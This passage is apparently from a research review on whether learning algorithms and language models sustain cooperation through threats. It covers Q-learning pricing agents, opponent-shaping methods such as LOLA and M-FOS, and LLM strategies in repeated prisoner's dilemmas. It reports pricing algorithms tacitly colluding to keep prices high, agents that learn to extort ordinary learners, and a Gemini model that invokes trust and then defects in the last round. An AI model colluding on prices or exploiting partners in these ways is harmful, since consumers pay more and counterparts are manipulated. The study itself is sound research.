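By the end, both firms were charging the high price about 75% of the time. The pairs in the first two rows account for at most 43 of those 75 percentage points, so at least two fifths of the high-price rounds came from pairs that were not in equilibrium. Some agents in those pairs may still have punished price cuts.

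The pairs that learned threats did so at about the time theory predicts. A firm has little reason to cooperate if it expects its rival to choose at random very often. In this market, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only once random moves make up less than about 52% of choices, and win-stay, lose-shift only once they fall below 29%. Under the exploration schedule that den Boer and colleagues used, random moves fell below these thresholds after about 6,600 and 12,300 rounds, and pairs began to settle on each strategy at about those times. This fits the idea that incentives shaped the threats, though many pairs never learned one.

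### What the forced price cut left out

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested 1,024 trained pairs of pricing algorithms in Calvano's market with learning switched off. Their collusion index measures prices instead of profits, with 0 for the competitive price and 1 for the monopoly price. The index averaged 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

They first repeated the forced price cut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 98% of pairs both firms went back to their old prices or their old cycle, after 4.7 rounds on average. On average, the cut earned an extra 0.035 in the round itself and lost 0.208 in later rounds, and it was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. Den Boer and colleagues had objected that Calvano's averages might hide many pairs that behaved differently, and these pair-by-pair counts largely answer the objection.

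The next test forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level. This gives its rival more customers and nothing to punish, yet in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, on average to about 1.51, before both firms returned to their old prices. Epivent and Lambin had already found such price wars after price increases. They pointed out that a rule of cutting prices in response to an increase can be part of an equilibrium but has no counterpart in documented human collusion.

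Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then started each pair from each of the 225 possible combinations of last-round prices. In 89% of pairs, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar result in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the agents could restart cooperation after any disruption. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue instead that if prices return from every starting point, their return after a price cut is not evidence that the agents have a rule for responding to cheating. Random tables also often led back to the old prices, though they took about 14 rounds instead of five.

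The most damaging result is that agents could raise their discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and by as much as 94%, by switching to the best plan against a fixed rival. That plan could involve more than a single price cut. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already making a best reply, and both agents did so in only one pair.

### A credible threat can look like a reflex

These results do not all count equally against a threat, as an example from Werner helps to show. In his market, 60 simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest firm if its price is 4 or less. Firms that charge the same price share the customers. Production costs nothing, and firms choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Werner uses 1 as the competitive price, and the monopoly price is 4. The agent that he selected as the best performer learned a simple rule for two-firm markets:

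1. If both firms charged 4 in the last round, charge 4.
2. If both charged 1, charge 4.
3. Otherwise, charge 1.

This is win-stay, lose-shift with prices. Two firms that follow it earn 120 each per round. A firm that undercuts at 3 earns 180, and then both charge 1 and earn 30 each before returning to 4. The cheater gains 60 and loses 90 one round later, so cheating isn't profitable if δ is at least 2/3. Neither firm can gain by refusing to charge 1 in the punishment round, because it would sell nothing at a higher price and earn nothing at 0, and the punishment would start again in both cases. The rule is therefore subgame-perfect at Werner's δ of 0.95.

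Yet two firms using this rule respond to a price rise to 5 exactly as they do to a cut, and they return to 4 within two rounds from any starting prices, so both patterns are compatible with a credible threat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this for the response to price rises, but they call the return from every starting point their pivotal test. Calculating the best plan gives better evidence, because it distinguishes Werner's rule, which no plan can exploit, from the agents they trained.

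That calculation is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that both agents were making a best reply in half of the sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that Calvano and colleagues checked only whether an agent could gain by changing its price once and then returning to its usual play. This fits Calvano and colleagues' description of solving a system of linear equations, because the equations for a full best reply are not linear. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, both findings can be true, because an agent that cannot gain from a single change along the usual path may still gain from a longer plan that leaves it.

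Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained the agents differently. They gave each pair two million rounds and reset the starting prices every 10,000 rounds, instead of continuing until the strategies were stable. When they retrained five pairs under Calvano's rule, the best plan still raised profit by 10.4% on average. Longer training may therefore make agents harder to exploit, but five pairs are too few to show how common genuine deterrence is under the original conditions.

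Werner's agents were better at deterring cheating. They learned strategies that made it unprofitable in 81% of his two-firm simulations and 63% of his three-firm simulations. With two firms, 39% of agents played some version of win-stay, lose-shift, another 39% used other one-round punishments, and 16% punished for longer. None played tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

The difference may arise because Werner's agents had more experience of each situation. With two firms, they had only 36 situations to learn about, compared with 225 in Calvano's market, and their exploration faded about 400 times more slowly than in Calvano's main setting. Kasberger and colleagues found that more exploration moved Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma towards win-stay, lose-shift when the conditions favoured cooperation. Agents in the larger market might learn better threats with much more exploration, but nobody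 can infer this from their high prices alone.

### Does the threat work on a stranger?

Calvano and colleagues also paired trained agents from different sessions. They switched off exploration but let the agents keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though it ended somewhat below its original level. They concluded that coordination was almost entirely specific to each pair.

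Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues found that, with learning turned off, agents paired with partners they hadn't trained with priced competitively on average in a version of the market with 20 prices. The researchers said the agents had overfitted to their training partners. Collusion did carry over to new partners when each agent could see only its own last price. An agent that can't see its rival's price can't react directly to a price cut, so this collusion may depend less on punishment.

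Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random pairings. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4% of the pairs priced below the competitive level. Even when they matched agents from pairs that had settled on the same price, the index was only 0.138. These figures are averages over all 225 starting points. Two agents that had each learned to stay at 1.78 would remain there if they started there, so the newly paired agents lack a shared way to return from other prices.

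The agents also failed to cooperate with a programmed grim-trigger player. This player started at the cooperative price and would have stayed there if the agents had not undercut it, but 77% of them did so within four rounds and set off permanent punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this as evidence that the agents have no working model of their opponent. The result is weaker evidence about whether threats sustained prices within the original pair, because an agent that had learned to cooperate at 1.78, and to treat every other price as a deviation, would also undercut a new opponent that charged 1.93.

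They attribute this to exploration fading just as the agents settle into a pattern. The agents keep visiting the same few situations, so their responses elsewhere stay close to the starting values or depend on a handful of trials. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare the result to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are correct about what happens but wrong about what that player never tries. High prices then survive because neither agent tries the plan that would exploit the other.

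If this is right, having more prices to choose from should weaken collusion, because the same amount of exploration has to cover more situations. The index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. But Calvano and colleagues, who trained their agents until they settled, still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices, so part of the decline may come from the fixed limit of two million rounds.

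Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their conclusions to tabular Q-learners, one demand model and δ = 0.95. They leave open whether agents based on neural networks learn real threats, and they don't dispute that consumers pay more. But if the coordination is specific to the pair of algorithms that learned together, a regulator could disrupt it by changing which algorithms compete with each other, at least until they learn to coordinate again.

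### Reading the agents' strategies as penal codes

Sivachandran and Paleja start from the opposite interpretation. They treat the strategies of colluding Q-learners as penal codes in Abreu's sense, which require an agent to behave differently after its rival has cheated. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 if an agent chooses its prices with the same probabilities in both cases and 1 if the two sets of prices do not overlap. They prove that the distance must be at least

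(1 − δ)Δ / (highest payoff − lowest payoff),

where Δ is the future profit that the punishment takes from the offender. For a threat that only just deters the best cut from the monopoly price in Calvano's market, the minimum is about 0.01, so even a very slight difference in behaviour satisfies it.

They then subtracted a penalty from an agent's reward in proportion to this distance. Collusion fell substantially both in games where firms chose prices and in games where they chose quantities. A version for agents with neural networks also reduced collusion in the pricing game. This suggests that responses to the rival's past conduct help keep prices high. It does not establish that those responses form a credible threat, because the penalty would equally disrupt a pair of agents whose tables merely led back to the old prices from any state.

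Sivachandran and Paleja call the penal-code interpretation a modelling assumption motivated by Calvano's experiment. The interpretation assumes more than the experiment found, because a penal code is subgame-perfect by definition, and Calvano and colleagues very rarely found subgame-perfect play.

### Would a firm choose this algorithm?

Den Boer and colleagues doubt that firms would use such Q-learners. At δ = 0.95, everything a firm earns after round 165 adds less than 0.1% to its total discounted profit, but the agents need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. In those first 165 rounds, they choose prices almost entirely at random. They still earn more than the competitive profit, but only because most of the 15 prices are above the competitive level. If the prices were spread evenly around that level, random pricing would earn 22% less than the competitive profit.

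Calvano and colleagues point out that their agents began to raise prices long before settling on a strategy, and suggest that firms could train agents in advance. But their rematching test showed that what an agent learns with one partner is of little immediate use with another.

A rival could also choose a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, which picks a price more often if it has been profitable and does not use the rival's past moves. The table gives the row firm's discounted profit at δ = 0.9999, on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

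| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses Q-learning | 49% | 26% |
| Firm uses Exp3 | 62% | 37% |

The available prices make all four figures positive, but their order makes the choice of algorithm a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more with Exp3 whichever of the two algorithms its rival uses, although both firms would earn more if both used Q-learning than if both used Exp3. Nothing in the Q-learners' training prepares them to punish a rival for switching to Exp3.

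### Are algorithms more collusive than people?

Werner compared his trained agents with people in the same market. He recruited 313 participants. Those who set prices played three matches, each with a 95% chance of continuing after every round. In mixed markets, people played against the selected agent, which no longer learned. The table shows average prices over all three matches for markets that included people.

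| | No algorithms | One algorithm | Two algorithms | Three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | – |
| Three firms | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

With two firms, algorithms clearly colluded more than people, whose average price reached only 2.84 in their last match. One algorithm facing one person did about as well as two people. With three firms, the algorithms' advantage disappeared as people gained experience. By the third match, people's average price was 2.40, not significantly different from the algorithms' 2.26.

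A single algorithm among three firms lowered prices, probably because it returns to the monopoly price only after all three firms have charged 4 or all three have charged 1. Two people who don't know this rule may find it hard to meet either condition, and the algorithm keeps charging 1 until they do. Its punishment can therefore prolong a price war with people, even though it deters cheating between two trained agents.

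Evidence from real markets suggests that pricing algorithms raise prices, but it cannot show whether threats keep them high. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose in local markets with two stations after both adopted pricing algorithms. Werner notes that outsiders cannot inspect these algorithms, so they cannot force one to cut its price and then calculate its rival's best reply.

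## Does it help to train against many partners or to anticipate their learning?

Most of the learners so far trained with a single partner and treated it as fixed, although it was also learning. To address this, researchers have tried training agents against a variety of partners and designing agents that account for their partner's learning.

Many of these experiments use the same game, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 2. The payoffs are therefore T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, and grim trigger's threshold is again 0.5. Some papers subtract 2 from every payoff, which leaves the incentives unchanged. The scores below have the 2 added back, so constant mutual cooperation earns 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0.

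### What an ordinary learner overlooks

Suppose Ben cooperates with probability y in every round. Ann cooperates with probability r if Ben cooperated in the last round, and defects if he defected. In the long run she cooperates in a share ry of the rounds, so the average payoffs are

Ann: 2y − ry

Ben: 2ry − y.

Ann and Ben are both ordinary learners. Each adjusts their own number in the direction that would raise their payoff if the other's number stayed the same, and the steeper the slope of that payoff, the bigger the adjustment. Ann's slope is −y because returning Ben's cooperation loses her points and, with y fixed, gains her nothing, so she lowers r. Ben's slope is 2r − 1, so he learns to cooperate more only while r is above 0.5.

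If r starts at 0.6 and y at 0.2, and each player moves by a tenth of the slope at each update, Ben cooperates more at first. After five updates, Ann's r has fallen to 0.48, and from then on Ben learns to defect. Each of Ann's updates would have raised her payoff if Ben had stayed the same, but together they removed his reason to cooperate.

### LOLA's extra term

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learning rule, LOLA, that includes the missing effect. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two players' behaviour, and V₁ and V₂ their expected discounted payoffs. An ordinary learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the partner's next update. If the partner is an ordinary learner with step size η, that update is

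Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂,

where ∇₂ means the slope with respect to θ₂. For a small update,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁.

Taking the slope of this with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA direction:

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies what player 1 gains from a change in the partner's behaviour by player 1's influence on the partner's next update. Foerster and colleagues ignore the dependence of ∇₂V₁ on θ₁.

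In the example, Ann gains 2 − r for each unit increase in y, and raising r by one unit raises Ben's slope by 2. Ann's slope becomes −y + 2η(2 − r). With η = 0.1, this is −0.2 + 0.28 = 0.08 at the starting point, so she now raises r. Including the part that LOLA leaves out would lower her slope by only 0.02.

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents that remembered only the previous round, using a discount factor of δ = 0.96 and running each setting 50 times. In some settings they calculated the gradients exactly, and in others the agents estimated them from play.

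| Pair | Gradients | Tit-for-tat play | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | Exact | 20.8% | 0.02 |
| LOLA learners | Exact | 81.0% | 0.94 |
| Ordinary learners | Estimated | 20.0% | 0.02 |
| LOLA learners | Estimated | 66.4% | 0.83 |

The percentages for tit-for-tat can't be the share of pairs that cooperated. If a fifth of the ordinary pairs had cooperated throughout, the average payoff would have been about 0.2. But the LOLA agents' responses support the tit-for-tat label, because after a one-sided defection the offender usually cooperated and the victim usually defected. At δ = 0.96 tit-for-tat makes defection unprofitable, although the victim would still do better to ignore a single defection.

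Nobody told the LOLA agents to reciprocate, but their learning rule accounted for how their conduct changes what the partner learns, which an ordinary learner cannot do. LOLA needs the partner's parameters or an estimate of them. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coloured coins, and an agent loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that had to estimate them did so about 60% of the time.

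Two LOLA learners also model each other incorrectly, since each treats the other as an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and a collision gives each a payoff of −100, LOLA pairs averaged almost −86.

### M-FOS and the exploitation of learners

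LOLA accounts for only the partner's next update. In the example, Ann would start lowering r again once y passed about 0.28, because the immediate payoff she lost by returning cooperation would then exceed the benefit of one more step in Ben's learning.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, looked further ahead with a method called M-FOS. They treated the partner's training as a longer game of 100 steps, each of which is a whole match. At each step, the M-FOS agent chooses a strategy for the match, and the partner then updates its own. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total payoff over all 100 steps. It needs no model of how the partner learns, though in the prisoner's dilemma it sees the numbers that define both players' current strategies.

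| Partner | M-FOS agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| LOLA learner | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The ordinary learner did worse than it would have by always defecting. The M-FOS agent played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then switched between extortion and plain defection faster than the learner could adjust.

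Extortion here is meant in the sense William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced in 2012. Suppose Ann keeps r at 0.6. Her long-run payoff is then 1.4 times Ben's cooperation rate and his is 0.2 times that rate, so she earns seven times as much as he does however he plays. Ben's best reply is to cooperate in every round, because he then earns 0.2 rather than 0. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS learned something close to such a strategy against a partner that nearly always switched to its best reply.

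LOLA had also exploited ordinary learners, but more mildly. A LOLA agent earned 0.72 against an ordinary learner, which earned 0.46, far more than the 0.01 that two ordinary learners earned together. The result for M-FOS against LOLA is less certain, because Lu and colleagues used two search methods and reported the better one. A genetic algorithm found the exploitative strategy, but with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm both agents earned about 0.97, close to full cooperation.

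Two M-FOS agents that train together from the start face the same problem as ordinary learners, but at the level of meta-learning. Lu and colleagues therefore paired each agent with ordinary learners at first and gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents. The final pairs mostly played tit-for-tat. The training schedule contributed to this result, because the agents learned to influence a partner before they met one that could influence them.

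### Why extortion can turn into cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why agents that extort ordinary learners end up cooperating with each other. Suppose Ann and Ben each return cooperation with probability r = 0.6, and δ is 0.96. If Ann cooperates, she loses 1 point now, but Ben's likely response is worth 2 × 0.6 × 0.96 = 1.15 points to her. Both therefore gain by cooperating more often, and even ordinary learning raises r for both, towards tit-for-tat at r = 1. If both had started with r below about 0.52, ordinary learning would have led them to defect.

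In one set of experiments with memory-one strategies, agents that took their partner's learning into account extorted ordinary learners, even when they started out always defecting. When two such agents then trained together, they became cooperative. A group containing both kinds also learned to cooperate. A group without ordinary learners stayed in mutual defection, because its members never saw how their actions changed another player's learning.

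This also explains why two LOLA learners earn little when they simulate many updates ahead. Each one simulates an ordinary learner that starts from its partner's current strategy. After a few updates, the simulated player still resembles the real partner, which resists extortion. After many updates, the simulated player has become easy to exploit, so both LOLA learners try to extort each other.

Meulemans and colleagues then trained neural networks with a method that requires neither the partner's parameters nor its learning rule. Each agent saw a record of several successive matches, in which its partner's behaviour changed as the partner learned. The agent was not told whether its partner was an ordinary learner. Ordinary learners update from a batch of many matches, so a move in one match affects how they later play in every match. The new method credits each move with its average effect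 across the batch. M-FOS's learning rule gives too much weight to the current match, and when used to train the same network, it led the whole group to defect.

The agents extorted ordinary learners and cooperated with one another. They behaved similarly in a game in which two players pick apples that grow faster if somebody cleans a nearby river. Ordinary learners did more of the cleaning but still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods. The agents thus had help in finding cooperation from both an objective that spanned the partner's learning updates and a supply of partners they could exploit.

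### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the calculation to a short formula. A move's advantage is how much more it earns a player than that player's average from the same situation. Many ordinary learners make a move more likely in proportion to its advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

A₁(t) + βδ × [sum over earlier rounds k of δᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k)] × A₂(t).

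The bracket measures how well the match has gone for the agent so far, A₂ is the move's advantage for the partner, and β scales the extra term.

Suppose βδ is 0.5 and cooperating has an advantage of −1 for Ann and 2 for Ben. If Ben has treated her well and the bracket is 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, so she learns to cooperate. If he has treated her badly and the bracket is −2, the total is −3, so she learns to defect.

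The formula comes close to writing reciprocity into the learning rule, but Duque and colleagues derived it by assuming that the partner maximises its own payoff and is more likely to choose moves that earn it more. They also showed that LOLA's update contains a similar product of advantages.

In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the agents saw the whole history of a 16-round match, with δ = 0.9, and trained against another agent that used the same rule. Over ten runs, their responses closely resembled tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated, and a partner that always defected could not exploit them.

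Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied Advantage Alignment to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning had pushed several models towards greedy play in all three games tested, including a prisoner's dilemma with the moves labelled A and B. With Advantage Alignment, the models trained against current and earlier versions of themselves and learned to cooperate while punishing greedy partners. When one of these models was frozen and a new learner trained against it, the learner moved towards cooperation instead of exploiting it. Training requires the partner's advantages, but the finished model plays without them.

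### Learning about the partner during a match

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without a special rule for shaping the partner. Their agents were small neural networks that could use the full history of the current 100-round match. Each agent played half its matches against another learner and half against a random memory-one strategy, whose five cooperation probabilities were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had.

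The learners came to cooperate with each other under two different training methods. They defected when Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies from training or told the learners who their partner was.

Weis and colleagues trace the cooperation to the agents' need to adapt during a match, and tested this explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against random strategies. It learned to work out how its partner responded and to switch to a best reply within the match.
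2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, since a player that adapts to its partner can be steered.
3. They trained two extorting agents together. Each drew more cooperation from the other within a match, and further training strengthened this.

Adapting within a match thus served the same purpose as the ordinary learners in Meulemans and colleagues' groups. The last stage was less reliable with A2C, a standard training method, and some pairs trained that way fell back into defection.

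The random strategies included few examples of reciprocity. With these payoffs, constant cooperation earns more in the long run than constant defection against only about 7% of them. They helped because they varied, which made it worthwhile to find out how a partner behaves. Q-learners in groups of ten mostly failed to cooperate when all their partners were also learners, so changing partners is not enough by itself. The result with random strategies is the closest in this section to unprompted discovery, although the designers still chose a mix of partners that rewards adaptation.

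The fixed length of the matches complicates the comparison with theory, because backward induction predicts defection. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for such small networks to behave as if the match had no end. Uncertainty about the partner may also help sustain cooperation, as it does in Kreps and colleagues' model. Agents defected when they knew their partner's identity, which fits an explanation based on either uncertainty or adaptation, but the staged experiments favour adaptation.

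### A pool that already contains reciprocators

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against a fixed collection of more than 170 others, including tit-for-tat and many that keep punishing an opponent for a past defection. These opponents did not learn. The training algorithms tested many versions of a strategy over whole matches and kept the highest-scoring ones.

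The trained strategies took the first 11 places in a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200-round matches and the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The best of them retaliated quickly but never defected first. When Harper and colleagues allowed only one round of memory and no randomness, training produced grim trigger. Q-learners with a fixed partner almost never sustained cooperation this way. A version that could randomise forgave about half of its partner's defections, but after defecting on a cooperator it always defected again.

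Whether grim trigger outscores constant defection depends on the opponents in the pool. In a pool of only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, grim trigger earns 600 points over 200 rounds against tit-for-tat and 199 against a defector, while constant defection earns 204 and 200. Grim trigger does better on average if more than one opponent in 397 plays tit-for-tat. If the defectors are replaced by players who always cooperate, constant defection earns 1,000 points from each of them and grim trigger only 600. Grim trigger then does better on average only if more than half the pool plays tit-for-tat.

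Harper and colleagues' training is therefore grade 3 on the earlier scale of help, because many of the partners already punished defection. It shows that a search guided only by scores can find a trigger strategy when the opponents reward one, but it cannot explain how reciprocity would begin among learners without such opponents.

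## What do language models play in repeated games when no strategy is named?

Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language model can play a repeated game straight away because its training has already given it habits. The simplest way to see them is to describe the payoffs and ask for a move.

Pal and colleagues tested five models without naming a strategy: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In the prompt, they called the moves L and R and gave the usual payoffs. They told the models that the interaction would last several rounds and that the final reward was the total number of points. They did not mention cooperation, punishment or the prisoner's dilemma.

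### The strategies of five models

The table shows how often each model chose the cooperative move, as a percentage of 50 answers to each question.

| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only this model defected | Both defected | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
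| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 | Generous tit-for-tat |

All five models keep cooperating once both players have cooperated, and all five usually or always punish a defection. They differ in whether they return to cooperation afterward. After one accidental defection, two copies of GPT-4o would defect forever, and two copies of Claude would take turns defecting. Two copies of GPT-5 would cooperate again after about three rounds on average. A GPT-5 player that has just defected defects again about half the time. When it does, both players defect in the same round and then cooperate.

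Pal and colleagues found that each of the five strategies is a best reply to itself in a game that never ends. When the game has a 0.01 probability of stopping after each round (δ = 0.99), only the GPT-4o and Llama strategies are still best replies to themselves.

The three strategies fail by very small margins. A player facing Claude's strategy does best by defecting in every round, as against any Forgiver player, but the advantage is only 0.01 points a round at δ = 0.99. GPT-5's strategy has the same weakness. Gemini's strategy fails because it sometimes opens with a defection. It averages 2.96 against a copy of itself, while Claude's strategy averages 2.98 against Gemini's.

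Llama's success is less certain than it looks. It did not punish 13 of 50 defections, so the true share it leaves unpunished could plausibly be between 16% and 40%. If that share were above about a third, a partner could gain by defecting once and then cooperating again.

### Do the models respond to the incentives?

Pal and colleagues next replaced "several rounds" with a stated stopping probability, using four values that correspond to δ of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Grim trigger is an equilibrium at all four, though only just at 0.5, so continued cooperation was not necessarily a mistake. But mild punishments are less effective when the game is likely to end sooner, so a model that reasons about incentives should become less forgiving as δ falls.

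GPT-5 cooperated after its own defection 86% of the time at δ = 0.99 and 18% at δ = 0.5. Gemini opened with cooperation less often as δ fell, although one table in the paper gives the rate at δ = 0.5 as 20% and another gives it as 46%. Claude played Forgiver at every δ.

Llama played grim trigger, which is always an equilibrium here, at every δ. Yet it had played generous tit-for-tat when the prompt said only "several rounds". When the prompt mentioned a 1% chance of stopping, Llama's rate of cooperation after its own defection fell from 98% to zero, although such a small chance hardly changes the value of future rounds. Llama therefore seems to have reacted to the mention of an ending and not to its probability.

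In the series of games where mutual cooperation pays 10 and mutual defection pays x, a player always gains x by defecting. The table shows what percentage of the time the models cooperated in the first round.

| x | Lowest δ for cooperation | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
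| 9 | 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| 10 | none below 1 | 100 | 28 | 100 | 16 | 100 |

At x = 10, mutual defection gives the players the same payoffs as mutual cooperation. Their payoffs always add up to 20, so cooperation can't raise the total and no threat can make it worthwhile. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still opened with cooperation every time, while GPT-5 mostly stopped doing so.

As x rose, the models' punishments changed more than their opening moves. GPT-4o played something close to win-stay, lose-shift at x = 1, where one round of punishment is enough, and something close to grim trigger from x = 2. GPT-5's probability of cooperating after mutual defection fell from 98% at x = 1 to 48% at x = 9. Claude played Forgiver at every value of x up to 9. At x = 9, a partner that always defected against Claude would alternate between payoffs of 19 and 9, averaging 14 per round, compared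 with 10 for cooperating. Llama forgave exploitation 86% of the time at x = 1, 26% at x = 2 and 60% at x = 3, a pattern the incentives don't explain.

In a control experiment, the prompt said there would be no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, Gemini cooperated in 8 of 50 answers, and Llama cooperated in all 50. Claude and GPT-4o thus responded to whether the game would continue, but their opening moves in the repeated game hardly depended on how much later rounds were worth. Because Llama cooperated even in a single game, its cooperative opening in the repeated game is not evidence that it took the partner's response into account.

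### What happens in a known last round?

Pal and colleagues also had the five models play one another, with the whole history in the prompt. When the models were told that the interaction would last at least ten rounds, they all cooperated throughout. When they were told it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round.

Backward induction depends on what each player believes about the other, but defecting in the last round gives a player more points whatever the other does. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning effort set to high, which may explain why it was the only model to defect in that round.

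Several newer models do the same. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including ten cooperation games. Four of those ten were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and several others were about contributing to a common pool. The prompt gave the number of rounds, usually ten, showed the full history and labelled the moves with random letters. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent for some of the models.

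| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | below 2.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of games through round nine and in none in round ten. Its written reasoning referred to trust and reputation through round nine and to strategy and defection after that, although nobody had explained reputation to it. Affonso compares this to the equilibrium in Kreps and colleagues' model, where a rational player imitates a tit-for-tat player until near the end. The evidence doesn't fully support this comparison, because Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed programs, and a player doesn't need a theory of reputation to see that nobody can punish a defection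 in the last round.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as a goal in itself, since they still cooperated in more than half of final rounds, but acknowledges that they may simply not have applied backward induction. The final-round rate is also hard to interpret because it pools games against many programs, some of which always defect. Claude Opus 4.6 began with almost 100% cooperation, and much of its decline to 57% may be ordinary retaliation. If so, it may have cooperated in nearly every final round against partners that had cooperated until then, which would make it even easier to exploit at the end than the pooled rate implies.

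Affonso also describes the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders whose play is consistent with grim trigger, because they rarely cooperate right after a defection, but tit-for-tat never does so either. To tell the two strategies apart, a researcher has to see whether the model cooperates again after its partner resumes cooperating.

### Do newer models cooperate more?

Older models often failed at simpler tasks. Pal and colleagues summarise a study by Fontana and colleagues, *Nicer than humans*, in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds against partners that cooperated with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating even when the partner cooperated less than 30% of the time. Against a partner that always defected, Llama 2 began to cooperate unconditionally after round 50. Llama 3 behaved more like a grim-trigger player.

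In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 also played much like grim trigger. It cooperated at first and never again after a single defection. Changing the names of the moves, or describing the payoffs as dollars or coins, made no difference. When told that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 became willing to resume cooperation. But it defected in every round when told of even a tiny probability that the game would end. GPT-4o did not react this way in Pal and colleagues' experiment.

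Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolutionary tournaments alongside ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Strategies with higher scores had more copies in the next round of matches. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, Claude retaliated but forgave, Gemini exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against defectors, and OpenAI's models cooperated more than the others. These are average tendencies, so they do not identify the strategy each model used.

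Affonso reports that cooperation rates changed greatly between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for 3 Flash. These trends don't apply to every model a company makes, since OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

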